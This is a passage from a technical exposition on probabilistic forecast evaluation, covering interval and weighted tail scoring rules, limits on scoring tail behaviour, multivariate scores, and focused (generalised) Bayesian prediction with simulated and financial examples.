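Some summaries, such as the variance, have no strictly consistent scoring function. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 10 both have a variance of zero. If a forecast of zero got the best score in both cases, it would also get the best expected score when the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, because that expected score is the average of the two scores. But the variance is then 25. The same problem affects expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk that averages the losses in, say, the worst 2.5% of cases.

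Both can be scored as part of a pair: the variance with the mean, and expected shortfall with the quantile where the worst cases begin. For the mean m and variance σ² of a forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is

S(P, y) = −log σ² − (y − m)²/σ²

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean and variance, and it ranks forecasts the same way as the log score of a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It is useful when a forecaster can defend those two numbers but not a full density. It is just as sensitive to outliers as that log score.

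An interval forecast is a pair of quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

S = −(u − l) − (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l
S = −(u − l) if y is between l and u
S = −(u − l) − (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

The score subtracts the interval's width, plus a penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside. For a 90% interval, α = 0.1 and the penalty is 20 per unit. If the interval runs from 10 to 20 and the outcome is 22, the score is −10 − 40 = −50. Raising the upper end slightly lowers the score by 1 per unit of added width, but reduces the penalty by 20 per unit if the outcome lies above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the upper end is more than 1/20, so the best upper end leaves exactly 5% probability above it.

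Counting how many intervals contain the outcome does not work, because a forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving an enormous interval nine times out of ten and a useless one the tenth time. The interval score prevents this, but it evaluates only the forecast's two endpoints. It also favors intervals that leave equal probability below and above them, which for a skewed distribution are generally not the shortest intervals with the same coverage.

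### A tail or a region

If a user who cares about extreme events scores only the cases in which one occurred, a forecaster's best strategy is always to predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, to illustrate how people judge forecasts after a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

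Scoring only certain outcomes means multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for those outcomes and 0 for the rest. If the true density is q(y), the expected weighted score is proportional to the expected ordinary score under the density w(y)q(y)/∫w(x)q(x)dx. Because the ordinary score is proper, the best forecast is that density rather than q. If only outcomes above a threshold are scored, the best forecast puts all its probability above the threshold, however rare such outcomes are.

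Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that varied between cases. A perfect forecaster knew μ. An ignorant forecaster always stated N(0, 1), the correct distribution for someone who doesn't know μ. An extremist knew μ but added 2.5 to the mean of every forecast. About 5% of outcomes exceeded 1.64.

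| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.46 | −0.96 | −0.018 | −0.164 |
| Ignorant | −0.57 | −1.48 | −0.019 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −2.05 | −0.79 | −0.575 | −2.205 |

When only extreme outcomes are scored, the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster. The same happens under the log score. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If μ determined the outcome almost completely, the perfect forecaster would score better even on the extreme cases.

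The last two columns emphasise the same region with proper rules. For a region A, the censored likelihood score is

S(P, y) = log p(y) if y is in A
S(P, y) = log(1 − P(A)) if y is outside A

This is the log score for someone who sees the exact outcome if it falls inside the region, but otherwise learns only that it fell outside. It scores every case, so it penalizes false alarms. Suppose the region has a true probability of 5% and an alarmist states 50%, with the right distribution shape inside the region. When the outcome falls in the region, the alarmist gains log 10 = 2.30 over an honest forecaster. When it does not, the alarmist loses log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64. On average, the alarmist loses 0.95 × 0.64 − 0.05 × 2.30 ≈ 0.49.

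The related conditional likelihood score is log[p(y)/P(A)] when the outcome y falls in the region A, and zero otherwise. It rewards the right shape within the region but does not measure whether the region's total probability is right, so it is a poor choice for someone who needs to know how likely a flood is.

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Patton used for stock returns, weights thresholds instead of outcomes:

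S(P, y) = −∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

If w is 1 above a level r and 0 below it, the user can compute this rule by raising every simulated draw below r to r, doing the same to the outcome, and calculating the ordinary CRPS. The rule needs no density and gives credit for near misses inside the region. The censored likelihood score is better for a user who needs accurate densities there, as long as the forecast density is never zero in that region.

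The quantile-weighted CRPS builds on the fact that the CRPS is twice the quantile score added up over all levels. With q_τ the forecast's quantile at level τ and v(τ) the chosen weight,

S(P, y) = −2 ∫ v(τ) (1{y ≤ q_τ} − τ)(q_τ − y) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Setting v(τ) = τ² emphasises the upper part of every forecast, and unlike in threshold weighting, the emphasis moves with the forecast. An engineer whose flood wall is four metres high should weight thresholds above four metres, while a shop that wants to avoid running out of stock in both busy and quiet weeks should weight high quantiles.

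Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of quarterly US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing coefficients and volatility had the best CRPS over all quarters. In the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, a simpler model with constant volatility appeared best. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS for low growth, the more flexible model ranked first in forecasts of the current quarter and tied for first in forecasts four quarters ahead. The differences between models were generally less significant than under the ordinary CRPS.

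Weighted rules can favour the worse forecast when the region is so far into the tail that few outcomes reach it. If no outcome in the sample does, the censored likelihood score is log(1 − P(A)) in every case, so the forecast that gives the region the least probability scores highest. In one simulation with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. At high thresholds, tests with weighted scores rarely favoured the better forecast, and those with the censored likelihood score and the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favoured the normal as the threshold rose. The threshold should therefore be low enough for a reasonable number of outcomes to exceed it. A weight that rises smoothly, such as a normal cumulative distribution function centred on r, also helps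 because it gives some weight to outcomes just below the threshold.

### Why no proper rule can settle the tail

Even with an ideal weight, you can't tell from a score how a distribution behaves in its far tail. Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1), and a forecaster reports a mixture of 99.9% N(0, 1) and 0.1% of a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The mixture has infinite variance and gives an outcome above 10 a probability of about 1 in 200,000, while the true probability is less than 1 in 10²³. But the mixture's density is at least 99.9% of the true density everywhere, so its expected log score is at most about 0.001 below the best possible. Its expected CRPS is worse than the best possible by only about 0.00000002.

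Shrinking the share of the t distribution makes the loss as small as one likes, but the variance stays infinite. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper rule has this weakness. Let Q be the truth, H a distribution with a heavier tail, and P the forecast that mixes in a share λ of H. Then

d(P, Q) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × d(Q, H)

If d(Q, H) is finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, even though P has the heavy tail of H for every λ above zero. Taillardat and colleagues had already shown this for the weighted CRPS, so putting extra weight on the tail does not solve the problem.

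Asking forecasters for a single number that describes the tail does not help either. For example, suppose the largest possible outcome is 10 under one distribution and 20 under another. Any mixture of the two has a maximum of 20, even if the second distribution has a share of one in a billion. But the expected score of each answer changes gradually with that share. If "10" scores strictly better than "20" when the share is zero, it still scores better when the share is tiny, although the correct answer is then 20. Brehmer and Strokorb extend this argument to the usual indices of how heavy a tail is. Under mild conditions, these indices differ from expected shortfall in that no scoring rule makes the true value the best answer, even when forecasters report them together with any finite number of other summaries.

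Tail forecasts can still be useful despite this result. With enough data, the user can apply any strictly proper rule to assess the forecast probability of exceeding a fixed level, such as four metres. But a good score is not evidence about levels far beyond anything in the data. Support for a particular tail at those levels has to come from elsewhere, such as physical limits or the theory of extremes.

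### Several outcomes at once

Some decisions depend on how outcomes move together. An emergency planner may need to know whether two rivers will flood on the same day, which can't be worked out from accurate forecasts for each river alone. The energy score handles several outcomes by replacing the absolute difference with the ordinary distance between two points, ‖X − y‖. It remains strictly proper, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is relatively insensitive to correlation.

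The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015 as a remedy, compares the differences between pairs of outcomes:

S(P, y) = −Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over pairs i and j, the weights wᵢⱼ set how much each pair counts, and p is a positive power. Suppose two outcomes are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and a forecaster forecasts each one's distribution correctly but treats them as independent.

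| Rule | Correct forecast | Forecast without correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, b = 1 | −0.843 | −0.868 |
| Variogram score, p = 1, one pair | −0.145 | −0.534 |

The energy score hardly changes, while the variogram penalty more than triples. But the variogram score is not strictly proper, because it depends only on differences between components. Adding 100 to every component of the forecast leaves it unchanged. The variogram score should therefore accompany a rule that is sensitive to the individual outcomes, such as the CRPS of each component or the energy score.

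For a quantity that develops over time, the order of events can matter too. Dodson and Dutta (2025), in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, criticise the usual weather scores for assessing each time step separately, which cannot reveal whether a model's simulated weather evolves realistically. Their rule treats each simulated forecast as a path and compares it with the observed path through the path's "signature", an infinite list of integrals that records how the components change together. With K as the measure of similarity between two paths, the score is

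S(P, y) = 2E K(X, y) − E K(X, X′)

It is strictly proper under some technical conditions, provided each path includes its starting level and the time of each observation. It takes longer to compute than the CRPS, and differences in score are harder to interpret, so it makes most sense when the whole sequence affects the decision.

### Matching the need to the rule

| What matters to the user | Rule | What the forecast must supply | Main weakness |
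|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | CRPS, or energy score with a chosen power | Simulated draws | Volatile cases dominate the average |
| Limited influence of outliers | β-score with β above 1 | Density | Discounts genuine extremes |
| The same, without a density | Robust CRPS | Simulated draws | One cap for calm and volatile cases |
| Relative errors across calm and volatile series | Scaled CRPS | Simulated draws | Ignores the absolute size of errors |
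| A mean, median or quantile | Matching consistent scoring function | One number | Ignores the rest of the forecast |
| A central interval | Interval score | Two end points | Ignores the shape inside and outside |
| Densities in a region | Censored likelihood score | Density inside, total probability outside | Favours light tails if few outcomes fall inside |
| Values beyond a fixed level | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Simulated draws | Same as for the censored likelihood score |
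| The upper or lower part of every forecast | Quantile-weighted CRPS | Quantiles | Also counts cases where that part is harmless |
| Several outcomes together | Energy score | Joint draws | Weak response to correlation |
| Dependence between outcomes | Variogram score, alongside another rule | Joint draws | Misses a shift common to all outcomes |
| A whole path over time | Signature kernel score | Simulated paths | Slow and hard to interpret |

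## Fitting a Bayesian forecast to the chosen rule

Ordinary Bayesian updating fits a model to the log score, even if the forecaster has chosen a different rule to suit the decision. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier, 2020) replaces the log score in the update with the chosen rule and keeps the rest of the Bayesian procedure.

### The procedure

Focused Bayesian prediction has five steps:

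1. Choose a model family and a prior p(θ). The family should be plausible but need not contain the truth.
2. For each value of θ, forecast every past outcome from the ones before it, and add up the scores to get a total, Sₙ(θ).
3. Multiply the prior by the exponential of the total score, scaled by a positive number w.
4. Draw many values of θ from the resulting distribution.
5. Average the forecasts of the next outcome over these draws.

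In symbols, the second and third steps are

Sₙ(θ) = Σ S(P_θ(· | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), yᵢ)

p_w(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × exp(w Sₙ(θ))

The result, p_w, is a generalised posterior. If S is the log score and w = 1, the exponential of the total is the product of the densities p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, θ), which is the likelihood, so p_w is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

The sampling step usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the parameter values at random and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a nearby value θ′ and moves there with probability

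min{1, [p(θ′)/p(θ)] × exp(w[Sₙ(θ′) − Sₙ(θ)])}

A forecaster who already has such a program for an ordinary posterior only needs to replace the log-likelihood with w Sₙ(θ).

In the earlier example, the event has true probability 0.7, and the two candidates, 0.5 and 0.88, have equal prior weights. If the event happens in seven of the first ten cases, the total Brier scores are −2.500 for 0.5 and −2.424 for 0.88. With w = 1, the candidate 0.88 gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−0.076)) = 0.519, and the forecast is 0.481 × 0.5 + 0.519 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70. The table shows what happens if the event continues to occur in exactly 70% of cases.

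| Cases observed | Log score, w = 1 | Brier score, w = 1 | Brier score, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Ordinary updating ends at 0.5 and the Brier update ends at 0.88, each the best candidate under its own rule. A scale of 10 has the same effect as observing the same data ten times, so the Brier update still ends at 0.88 but gets there faster.

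Neither update stays at the true value of 0.7, because the posterior eventually concentrates on a single member of the family. To keep an average of the candidates, the forecaster has to make the mixing weight a parameter. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues include a family with such a parameter in their experiments.

### Setting the scale

For the log score, the probability model fixes the scale at 1. Other rules have no fixed scale, because multiplying a score by a constant changes how fast the posterior moves but not how the score ranks forecasts. Brier's original score, for example, is twice the modern one, so half the scale gives the same posterior.

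Loaiza-Maya and colleagues keep w = 1 for the censored likelihood score, since it is the log-likelihood for data recorded exactly only inside the region of interest. For the CRPS, they try to make the generalised posterior about as spread out as the ordinary one. Finding the scale that does this exactly would take a lot of computing, so they use an approximation:

w = (average total log score) / (average total CRPS)

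Both averages run over draws from the ordinary posterior, so the forecaster has to compute that posterior first.

A simple case shows how rough this approximation can be. Suppose the outcomes come from N(μ, 1), only μ is unknown, and the prior is nearly flat. The ordinary posterior for μ has variance 1/n and the CRPS posterior has variance of about 1.77/(wn), so the two are equal when w is about 1.77. The expected log score is −1.419 and the expected CRPS is −0.564, so the formula instead gives w ≈ 2.51, which makes the standard deviation of the CRPS posterior about 16% smaller than that of the ordinary posterior.

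The formula also depends on the units. If we express the same outcomes in units 100 times larger, their standard deviation is 0.01, the expected log score is +3.19 and the expected CRPS is −0.0056. The ratio is then negative, so the update would favour the worst parameter values. Standardising the data first avoids this.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) instead proposed choosing the scale so that the posterior spread reflects how much the score-based estimate would vary from sample to sample. In this example, matching the variances gives w ≈ 1.69.

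For forecasting, these differences matter mainly in small samples. With 100 observations, the forecast variance is about 1.018 for w = 1 and 1.007 for w = 2.51. With only five, it is roughly 1.35 and 1.14. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2021) report in *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* that the scale had little effect on accuracy in reasonably large samples. They use w = 1 throughout and leave small samples to future work.

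### Where the posterior settles

As data accumulate, the generalised posterior concentrates on θ_S, the best-fitting parameter under the chosen rule, for the same reason as in ordinary updating, but with the rule's divergence in place of the KL divergence. The scale w multiplies the gaps between divergences but does not change which θ has the smallest divergence. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues prove concentration at the rate 1/√n, including for dependent data, as long as w approaches a positive constant. Their main conditions are a single best parameter, a total score that is smooth around it, and a prior that does not exclude it. They note that the conditions on the score can be verified from existing results for the log score in two standard volatility models, but they leave the CRPS, censored likelihood and interval scores to future work.

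They also compare focused prediction with direct optimisation, in which a forecaster finds the θ with the highest total score and allows for sampling error in that estimate. The total variation distance between the two forecasts goes to zero as the sample grows, so the Bayesian version has no long-run advantage in accuracy. It may help in smaller samples, where the prior can add information and averaging takes account of uncertainty about θ.

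The agreement applies to forecasts but not to statements about θ. Quadrupling w halves the width of a posterior interval for θ, even in a huge sample. A 95% posterior interval need not contain the best-fitting value of θ 95% of the time.

### Simulated stock returns

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated daily returns with changing volatility and a long left tail. They fitted each model to the first 500 returns, forecast the next one, added that return to the data and repeated this until they had 2,000 forecasts.

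The simplest model, a Gaussian ARCH(1), treats each return as normal with mean θ₁ and variance θ₂ + θ₃(yₜ₋₁ − θ₁)², so a large move on one day raises the variance on the next. This model misspecifies both the volatility and the shape of the distribution. The table gives average scores on new data, including the censored likelihood score for each tail.

| Rule used for fitting | Log score | CRPS | Lower 10% tail | Upper 10% tail |
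|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (ordinary Bayes) | −1.3605 | −0.5299 | −0.4089 | −0.2745 |
| CRPS | −1.3663 | −0.5290 | −0.4206 | −0.2775 |
| Lower 10% tail | −1.4442 | −0.5558 | −0.3943 | −0.3833 |
| Upper 10% tail | −3.0067 | −0.6747 | −1.4157 | −0.2397 |

Each of these fits scores best in its own column, but the gains vary widely. Fitting to the CRPS improves the CRPS by only 0.0009. Fitting to the upper tail raises that tail's score by 0.035 and lowers the log score by 1.65.

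A normal distribution is symmetric, while the simulated returns have a short right tail and a long left one, so the ordinary fit extends too far to the right. Only 6.2% of returns exceeded its 90% quantile, instead of 10%. Fitting to the upper tail brought this share to 8.5%, but 47.1% of returns then fell below the forecast's 10% quantile. This forecast might suit a trader who has sold the asset short and loses money only when the price jumps, but it would badly mislead anyone who owns the asset about the risk of low returns.

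A better model removes most of the conflict. The GARCH(1,1) model in the next table adds the previous day's variance to the ARCH equation, so volatility persists, but it is still symmetric. The mixture combines a GARCH model with an ARCH model whose errors are skewed.

| Model | Upper-tail score, ordinary Bayes | Upper-tail score, fitted to that tail | Log score, ordinary Bayes | Log score, fitted to the upper tail |
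|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | −0.2745 | −0.2397 | −1.3605 | −3.0067 |
| GARCH | −0.2747 | −0.2347 | −1.3355 | −3.1207 |
| Mixture | −0.2447 | −0.2406 | −1.2901 | −1.2902 |

The GARCH model describes volatility better, but the gain from fitting to the tail is as large as before because the model still has the wrong shape. With the mixture, fitting to the tail gains almost nothing and barely worsens the log score. This is partly because Loaiza-Maya and colleagues fixed the parameters of both component models and left only the mixing weight free, so changing the rule could not change the forecast much.

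Switching from ARCH to the mixture under ordinary Bayes gives about 86% of the upper-tail improvement that comes from fitting ARCH to that tail, and it also improves the log score. A forecaster who can find a model with the right shape should therefore try that model first.

Small gains also take time to appear. In the lower tail, the focused ARCH forecast showed a visible advantage only after about 600 forecasts, when the model was being fitted to more than 1,100 observations.

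### Value at risk

Banks use value at risk, a quantile of the forecast return, to judge how much they could lose. If the forecast is right, 10% of returns should fall below its 10% quantile. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues checked whether this held for 2,000 daily returns on a US dollar currency index and 2,000 on the S&P 500 stock index, again with the ARCH model. In the table, each focused forecast was fitted to the matching tail.

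| Returns that should be | Target | Dollar index, ordinary | Dollar index, focused | S&P 500, ordinary | S&P 500, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 10% quantile | 10% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Below the 20% quantile | 20% | 14.2% | 18.0% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Above the 80% quantile | 20% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| Above the 90% quantile | 10% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 7.8% |

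The focused forecast is closer to the target in all eight comparisons. The ordinary forecasts place these quantiles too far out, which would lead a bank to set aside more money than it needs. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues also tested whether the right share of returns fell beyond each quantile and whether those returns were independent rather than clustered. At the 1% level, the test rejected seven of the eight ordinary forecasts but only two of the eight focused ones, and those two were both for the upper tail of the S&P 500.

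Fitting to the wrong tail made the forecasts worse. With the model fitted to the upper 10% tail of the dollar index, only 1.5% of returns fell below the predicted 10% quantile.

The stock data also show how much the model matters. For the lower 10% tail of the S&P 500, fitting the ARCH model to that tail raised its score from −0.4975 to −0.4661. The GARCH model scored −0.4251 under ordinary Bayes, and fitting it to the tail added only 0.004.

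### The 23,000 annual series

The organisers of the 2018 M4 competition asked forecasters to predict 100,000 time series. In one category, they judged prediction intervals by the interval score, averaged over the forecast horizons and divided by a measure of how much the series normally changes. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues used this rule to fit a standard exponential smoothing model, which gives more weight to recent observations, to each of the 23,000 annual series. The organisers had entered the same type of model, fitted by maximum likelihood, and came fourth in the category.

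| Method | Mean score | Median score | Series on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | −23.90 | −16.18 | 4,022 |
| Second place | −27.48 | −16.09 | 4,532 |
| Third place | −30.20 | −18.47 | 3,547 |
| Fourth place, exponential smoothing | −34.90 | −15.49 | 5,076 |
| Exponential smoothing, focused | −34.04 | −14.70 | 5,823 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because both use the same model for each series. Focusing brought the mean score about 2% closer to zero and the median score about 5% closer. But the organisers' entry used a single parameter estimate, so some of this improvement may come from averaging over a posterior rather than from the change of rule.

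The focused method was best on more series than any other, but the top three competitors had much better mean scores. Both exponential smoothing methods did very badly on a small share of series, and changing the scoring rule did little to prevent this. The focused method may suit a user who forecasts one typical series, but the competition winner is the better choice when losses add up across all the series.

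### Large models

MCMC becomes slow when a model has many parameters, because every proposed move requires a new total score and the algorithm has more directions to explore. Frazier and colleagues replace sampling with variational Bayes, which looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. They treat the parameters as independent and normal, and adjust their means and variances to maximise

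E_q[w Sₙ(θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ)]

where q is the approximate posterior. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from q to the generalised posterior.

The approximation ignores dependence between parameters and can give the wrong amount of uncertainty about them. However, Frazier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its forecasts approach those from the exact generalised posterior as the sample grows. These conditions exclude models with a separate hidden variable for each time point, such as a stochastic volatility model.

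The comparison of the two methods used 5,000 forecasts from a GARCH model fitted to data with a different volatility process. When the model was fitted to the upper 10% tail, its score for that tail was −0.2292 with MCMC and −0.2291 with the approximation. The interval scores were −2.2030 with MCMC and −2.2033 with the approximation.

The benefit of focusing varied in larger models. With an 81-parameter mixture of autoregressive models, fitting to the interval score improved that score only from −5.589 to −5.550. With a small neural network, the benefit grew as inputs were added. When the network's only input was the previous outcome, fitting to the lower 10% tail raised that tail's score from −0.489 to −0.460. With two more inputs, the same fitting raised it from −0.483 to −0.394. The extra inputs improved the network's forecasts overall, but its forecast distribution was still normal and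 the data were skewed.

Frazier and colleagues also applied the mixture to all 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition. It was best on 858 series, the second-highest count after a method that was best on 2,060, but it ranked 11th of 12 by mean interval score. They did not fit the same mixture by ordinary Bayes, so these results do not show how much the change of rule contributed. They warn that a good score does not guarantee that a forecast's intervals contain the outcome as often as they should.

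### Models without a usable likelihood

Some models are easy to simulate but have a likelihood that is impractical to compute. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) handles these by drawing θ from the prior, simulating a dataset, and keeping θ if summaries of the simulated data, such as the mean and variance, are close enough to those of the real data. Approximate Bayesian forecasting then averages the model's forecasts over the kept values of θ. Martin and colleagues point out that the information in the summaries limits the quality of the approximation.

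Frazier and co-authors showed in 2019 that ABC forecasts can be close to exact ones even when the ABC posterior is not close to the exact posterior. This result, which Wang and Nott (2026) recount in *Learning the distance for ABC and localized neural posterior estimation*, holds when the model is correct, the sample is large and both posteriors concentrate on the true parameter. For wrong models, Weerasinghe and colleagues proposed in 2025 to fit a simpler auxiliary model by the chosen scoring rule and use the gradient of its score as the summary statistics for ABC.

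Wang and Nott instead keep the summaries and adjust the weight of each one in the distance between simulated and real data. They search for the weights that give the best out-of-sample score under the chosen rule. This can reduce the influence of features that a wrong model cannot reproduce. They apply the same idea to a neural network that estimates the posterior, using the distance to select which simulations train the network. In both cases, they report better forecasts on simulated and real data.

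These methods use the score to decide which data features the model should match, whereas focused prediction puts the score directly into the posterior. If a simpler model with computable forecasts is good enough, focused prediction can use that model and avoid ABC.

### Belief or decision rule

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that the generalised posterior usually does not represent beliefs about θ. They prove that it equals an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the scaled score is the log-likelihood of some probability model, apart from a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, a set of weights chosen to do well under a stated loss.

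If the region is fixed in advance, the censored likelihood score with w = 1 meets their condition, as the standard log score does, because it is the log-likelihood of the censored data. The posterior is then a genuine belief under a model of those data. But the forecast uses the original family outside the region, where the update did not test the family's shape against the data. This is why the upper-tail fit could be so inaccurate for large losses.

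For a normal forecast with known σ and unknown centre μ, exp(w × CRPS) integrates to the same value for every μ, so updating with the CRPS is ordinary Bayes for a model with heavier tails than the normal. If σ is also unknown, the integral changes with σ, and the update can no longer be interpreted this way.

For a decision posterior, McAlinn and Takanashi offer a different justification. The generalised posterior is the distribution q over θ that maximises

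E_q[Sₙ(θ)] − (1/w) × KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards good scores on past data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Without the penalty, all the weight would go to the parameter value with the highest total score. The scale w determines how readily the data move the weights away from the prior, so the forecaster has to justify it like any other part of the decision problem.

McAlinn and Takanashi derive the KL penalty from several assumptions, including that unrelated problems should have unrelated solutions. They caution that this assumption may be unreasonable for dependent time series, which much of forecasting involves. In those applications, the exponential formula is convenient, but coherence does not require it.

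The biggest practical loss is the marginal likelihood, which is the normalising constant of an ordinary posterior. The constant of a decision posterior,

Z = ∫ exp(w Sₙ(θ)) p(θ) dθ

is not a probability of the data, so Bayes factors cannot use it. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is −p² + 2py − y². One programmer might keep the last term and another might drop it because it does not depend on the forecast. Their posteriors and forecasts are identical. But if the event happens seven times and w = 1, their values of Z differ by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. A Bayes factor that mixed the two conventions would be wrong by that factor.

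Measuring each model's scores relative to that model's best total removes the ambiguity, but also the information about how well each model fits. If everyone uses the same convention, the ratio is reproducible, but it still depends on w and is not a ratio of probabilities.

| | Belief posterior | Decision posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beliefs about θ | A default to depart from at a cost |
| Posterior weights | Degrees of belief | Weights chosen for good scores |
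| Scale | Fixed by the probability model | A choice to justify |
| Normalising constant | Probability of the data | Not evidence for the model |
| Updating in batches | Same result as all at once | Same result if w stays fixed |

The forecasts remain usable because they are still probability distributions, and the user can score them on new data with any proper rule. These scores do not depend on terms that cancel from the posterior, so McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by predictive scores instead of Z.

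Averaging forecasts over the posterior also remains sensible. McAlinn and Takanashi describe the posterior as a randomised decision, which would mean drawing one θ and using its forecast. Under the log score, Brier score and CRPS, the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. For example, with equal weights on forecasts of 0.5 and 0.88, the averaged forecast of 0.69 has a Brier score 0.036 better than the expected score from choosing one of the two at random, whether or not the event happens.

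A forecaster who already accepts that every candidate model is wrong loses less than it appears from the table, because ordinary posterior probabilities and marginal likelihoods do not have their usual meaning in that case either. The loss is more serious for someone who also wants to draw conclusions about θ, such as whether a policy had an effect. They should use a separate analysis for that, because a posterior tuned to forecast the upper tail of returns may contain little information about anything else.

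## When fitting to the chosen rule pays and when it does not

Fitting a model to the user's own rule brought large gains in some of the previous section's experiments and almost none in others. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) investigate why in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*. They call a forecast fitted to a rule coherent if no forecast fitted to another rule scores better by that rule on new data, and strictly coherent if it beats all the others. If the model is correct, all the fits converge, so none can keep beating the others. Strict coherence under a wrong model would justify changing the rule used for fitting, but it does not always hold.

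### One model in three situations

Martin and colleagues fitted the Gaussian ARCH(1) model from the previous section under each of six rules: the log score, the CRPS, and the censored likelihood score for the lower 10%, lower 20%, upper 20% and upper 10% tails. For each rule, they started with 1,000 simulated returns, again refitted the model after each new return, and made 5,000 forecasts. Each fit was a single best estimate rather than a posterior. They then scored every set of forecasts by all six rules.

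In the first situation, the model is correct. In the second, the true returns have persistent volatility and heavy tails, which come from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The third uses the same kind of data, but the model's mean is fixed at zero. The table gives the average score for the lower 10% tail.

| Rule used for fitting | Correct model | Wrong model, free mean | Wrong model, mean fixed at zero |
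|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.376 | −0.568 | −0.568 |
| CRPS | −0.376 | −0.625 | −0.626 |
| Lower 10% tail | −0.377 | −0.520 | −0.565 |
| Lower 20% tail | −0.377 | −0.528 | −0.565 |
| Upper 20% tail | −0.381 | −0.725 | −0.564 |
| Upper 10% tail | −0.380 | −0.957 | −0.564 |

When the model is correct, the six fits perform almost equally well. The log-score fit does very slightly better in the lower tail than the fit to that tail, as we would expect from its efficiency.

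When the model is wrong and the mean is free, the fit to the lower 10% tail scores clearly best in that tail, and under each of the other five rules the fit to that rule also scores best. Compared with the log-score fit, however, the lower-tail fit gains only 0.048 in its own tail and loses 0.386 in the upper 10% tail and 0.417 in log score. The gain also shrinks as the model becomes less wrong. With ten degrees of freedom instead of three, the true distribution is closer to normal and the gain in the lower tail falls to 0.003. With 30, it is 0.001.

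Fixing the mean at zero removes nearly all of the gain from fitting to the chosen rule, and fits to the opposite tail do just as well as fits to the chosen one. Only fitting to the CRPS still clearly improves the score under its own rule. The loss of the gain is surprising at first, because the true mean is zero, so the restriction is correct.

### Why the model has to be able to move

As a simpler example, suppose the outcomes follow a Laplace distribution with density ½e^(−|y|), which has heavier tails than a normal, and the model is N(μ, s²). The user cares about the lowest 10% of outcomes, those below −1.61. The table shows the best-fitting parameters and the expected censored likelihood score for that region.

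| Forecast | μ | s | Probability of the region | Score for the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the log score | 0 | 1.41 | 12.8% | −0.4446 |
| Fitted to the region, μ fixed at zero | 0 | 1.49 | 14.0% | −0.4434 |
| Fitted to the region, μ free | 1.22 | 2.20 | 9.9% | −0.4266 |
| True distribution | | | 10% | −0.4251 |

The normal distribution needs a larger s to match the heavy tail. If its centre is fixed, a larger s also raises the region's total probability, which is already too high, so s increases only a little. If the centre is free, it can move to the right, away from the region. This offsets the effect of the larger s and brings the score close to the best possible. The gain over the log-score fit is 0.018 with a free centre and 0.001 with a fixed one. But the free-centre forecast gives a 43% probability to the highest 10% of outcomes.

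The example also shows why the opposite tail's fit did as well when the mean was fixed. With the mean fixed, the model and the truth are both symmetric around zero, so any value of s scores equally well in both tails, and the same value fits both best.

Martin and colleagues describe the fixed-mean model as incompatible with the data-generating process. A larger error in the model makes fitting to the chosen rule more useful only if adjusting some parameter can improve the score under that rule.

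### How many forecasts it takes to see a gain

Even a real gain may be hard to detect. Martin and colleagues rearranged a standard test of equal predictive ability to find the number of forecasts at which a difference becomes significant at the 5% level:

n* = 3.84 × (variance of the score differences) / (average score difference)²

For the heavy-tailed data and the model with a free mean, the results were roughly as follows:

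| Fits compared | Rule used for judging | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 10% tail and upper 10% tail | Either tail's score | 20 |
| Log score and either tail | Log score | 100 to 200 |
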